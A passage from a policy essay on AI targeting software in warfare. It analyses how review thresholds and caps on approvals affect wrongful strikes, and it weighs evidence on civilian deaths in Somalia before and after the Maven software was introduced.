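Slower review might make a force more selective. If reviewers can examine only 500 nominations a day, staff have a reason to raise the score needed for nomination so that reviewers see only the strongest cases.

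Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, and 95% of the higher-scoring half and 85% of the lower-scoring half are correct (these rates are also invented). If reviewers pick 500 at random, they receive 50 false nominations. If staff instead raise the threshold so that reviewers see only the higher-scoring half, the reviewers receive 25. If they miss 16% of errors in both cases, the number of wrong approvals falls from eight to four.

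Research by Chan, Han and colleagues on hospitals and public services gives this idea some mathematical support. In their main model, software flags people who may need a service, which makes them more likely to request it. When there are more requests than places, the provider picks at random. Places go unused if the software flags too few people, while flagging too many lets weaker cases take places from stronger ones.

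In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, 60% of flagged people request the service, compared with 10% of the others. Flagging the top 40 of 100 people produces 30 requests. With room for 40 requests, the provider should flag the top 60, but with room for only ten, it should flag the top 30. The gain in the second case is tiny, since on average about 7.1 of the ten people served would need the service, instead of 7.0.

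Choosing the right threshold mattered more in a simulation based on data from eight hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best one achieved.

The comparison with targeting is imperfect. The hospital model counts patients who need care and get it, so a false alarm mainly wastes a place, whereas a false nomination in targeting can kill a family. A force would have to give wrong approvals extra weight, which would usually call for a higher threshold. But a higher threshold doesn't help when the software gives a high score to a wrong target. In Minab, it might not have removed the school if the software relied on the old military label.

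Commanders must also accept a shorter list of targets. Five Israeli officers told Kingsley that the military encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day, which would discourage anyone from raising the threshold. But several elite units had more time to find a small number of high-value targets, so even a force in a hurry can put quality before quantity in some of its work.

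#### Six months without a strike

An American example suggests that demand for strikes can fall when approval becomes harder. In January 2021, the new Biden administration began routing most proposals for strikes in Somalia through the White House, which rejected a handful of them. The United States had carried out six strikes there in the first 19 days of the year. It then carried out none for six months, according to a news report reproduced by RallyPoint, a social network for members of the armed forces. Demand probably also fell because most of the 700 American troops in Somalia left.

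The next strike, on 20 July, did not need White House approval. U.S. Africa Command (2021) said it acted under "collective self-defense authority" to help Somali forces in active combat. Congresswoman Ilhan Omar (2021) wrote to President Biden asking for more information, noting that the term has "variable meanings" in national and international law.

The Somali troops were under attack, so the exemption may have worked as intended, even though this might look like relabelling. If it did not, one exempt strike still replaced very few of the strikes that would have happened at the earlier pace.

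### Maven in Somalia

Somalia also provides some of the only figures on civilian harm before and after a force introduced AI targeting software. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published jointly by The Intercept and Airwars, Shabibi (2026) compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017 with those for the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

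| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths therefore came from more strikes, and the rest from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance, since it is based on about nine harmful strikes before and a little over 30 after.

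The study cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms remains classified, according to the version of *Maven's dawn* (2026) on Airwars' website. The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who then led special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The change also reduced vetting by other government agencies, The Intercept (2019) reported, and the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

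The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some of their impact. They therefore explain less of the difference between the two periods, but they could still explain some of it, because commanders may have taken time to use their new freedom. A strike-cell analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 told The Intercept that there was "almost no quality control on the vetting", and that a strike had to meet fewer conditions than in Afghanistan. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reprinted the account.

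The study also reveals little about hurried review. The pace rose from about one strike every 11 days to one every five, which is not enough by itself to overwhelm a reviewer. The software may have produced far more nominations than there were strikes, but the study doesn't report how many nominations or reviewers there were, or how long each review took. Weak standards could have caused the damage even if everyone had plenty of time.

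The study's data on deaths are also uncertain. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates that American forces killed 91 to 167 civilians over the whole campaign, while the United States had confirmed five deaths. The study's two periods alone include at least 104 deaths, more than Airwars' lower estimate, so the two counts probably use different standards of evidence or different versions of the records.

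The study's more modest conclusion is sound. Shabibi found no evidence that introducing Maven reduced civilian harm, although its advocates claim such software can. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the summary of its reply gives no figures from Somalia.

Repeating the study for recent strikes would be harder because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. The United States had carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November, about one every three days (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

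### Which limits close which routes

A minimum review time is the easiest of the three limits to avoid, because staff who bypass review for a strike also skip the whole wait. It works better with a workload cap and a corroboration rule, provided both apply wherever staff might otherwise save time.

| Route | Combination that would close most of it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | A cap that also counts exempt strikes, and a second source for the claimed emergency | Emergencies that nobody can check, even afterwards |
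| Bulk approval | A minimum time, a second source and a place in the cap for each person or building | Groups of targets that share one mistaken source |
| Delegation | A cap on the whole force's approvals, with the same minimum time and second source at every rank | Less experienced officers making worse decisions |
| Shorter estimate or legal review | Separate minimum times for these checks, and independent evidence about civilians | Checks that staff perform badly but slowly |
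| Autonomous weapons | A force-wide cap that counts their attacks, and a separate rule on when a force may use them | Weapons that the definition leaves out |

A cap that counts exempt strikes must not stop troops from defending themselves. The force could let every self-defence strike go ahead but deduct it from the unit's allowance of ordinary strikes for the next day. Someone outside the unit would restore the allowance after confirming the danger was real. A unit in heavy fighting would lose little, while one that relabelled 40 ordinary strikes as self-defence would have 40 fewer the next day.

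To keep delegation from weakening the cap, it has to apply to the whole force, because the total allowed under a per-officer cap grows with the number of officers. The cap also needs protection from the commanders it restrains. On 8 October 2023, the Israeli military leadership set a limit of 500 on the number of civilians its strikes in Gaza could endanger each day, all strikes combined. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read this limit as a quota to fill. The leadership removed it two days later. A force-wide cap would be harder to drop in the first days of a war if only a civilian minister or the legislature could raise it.
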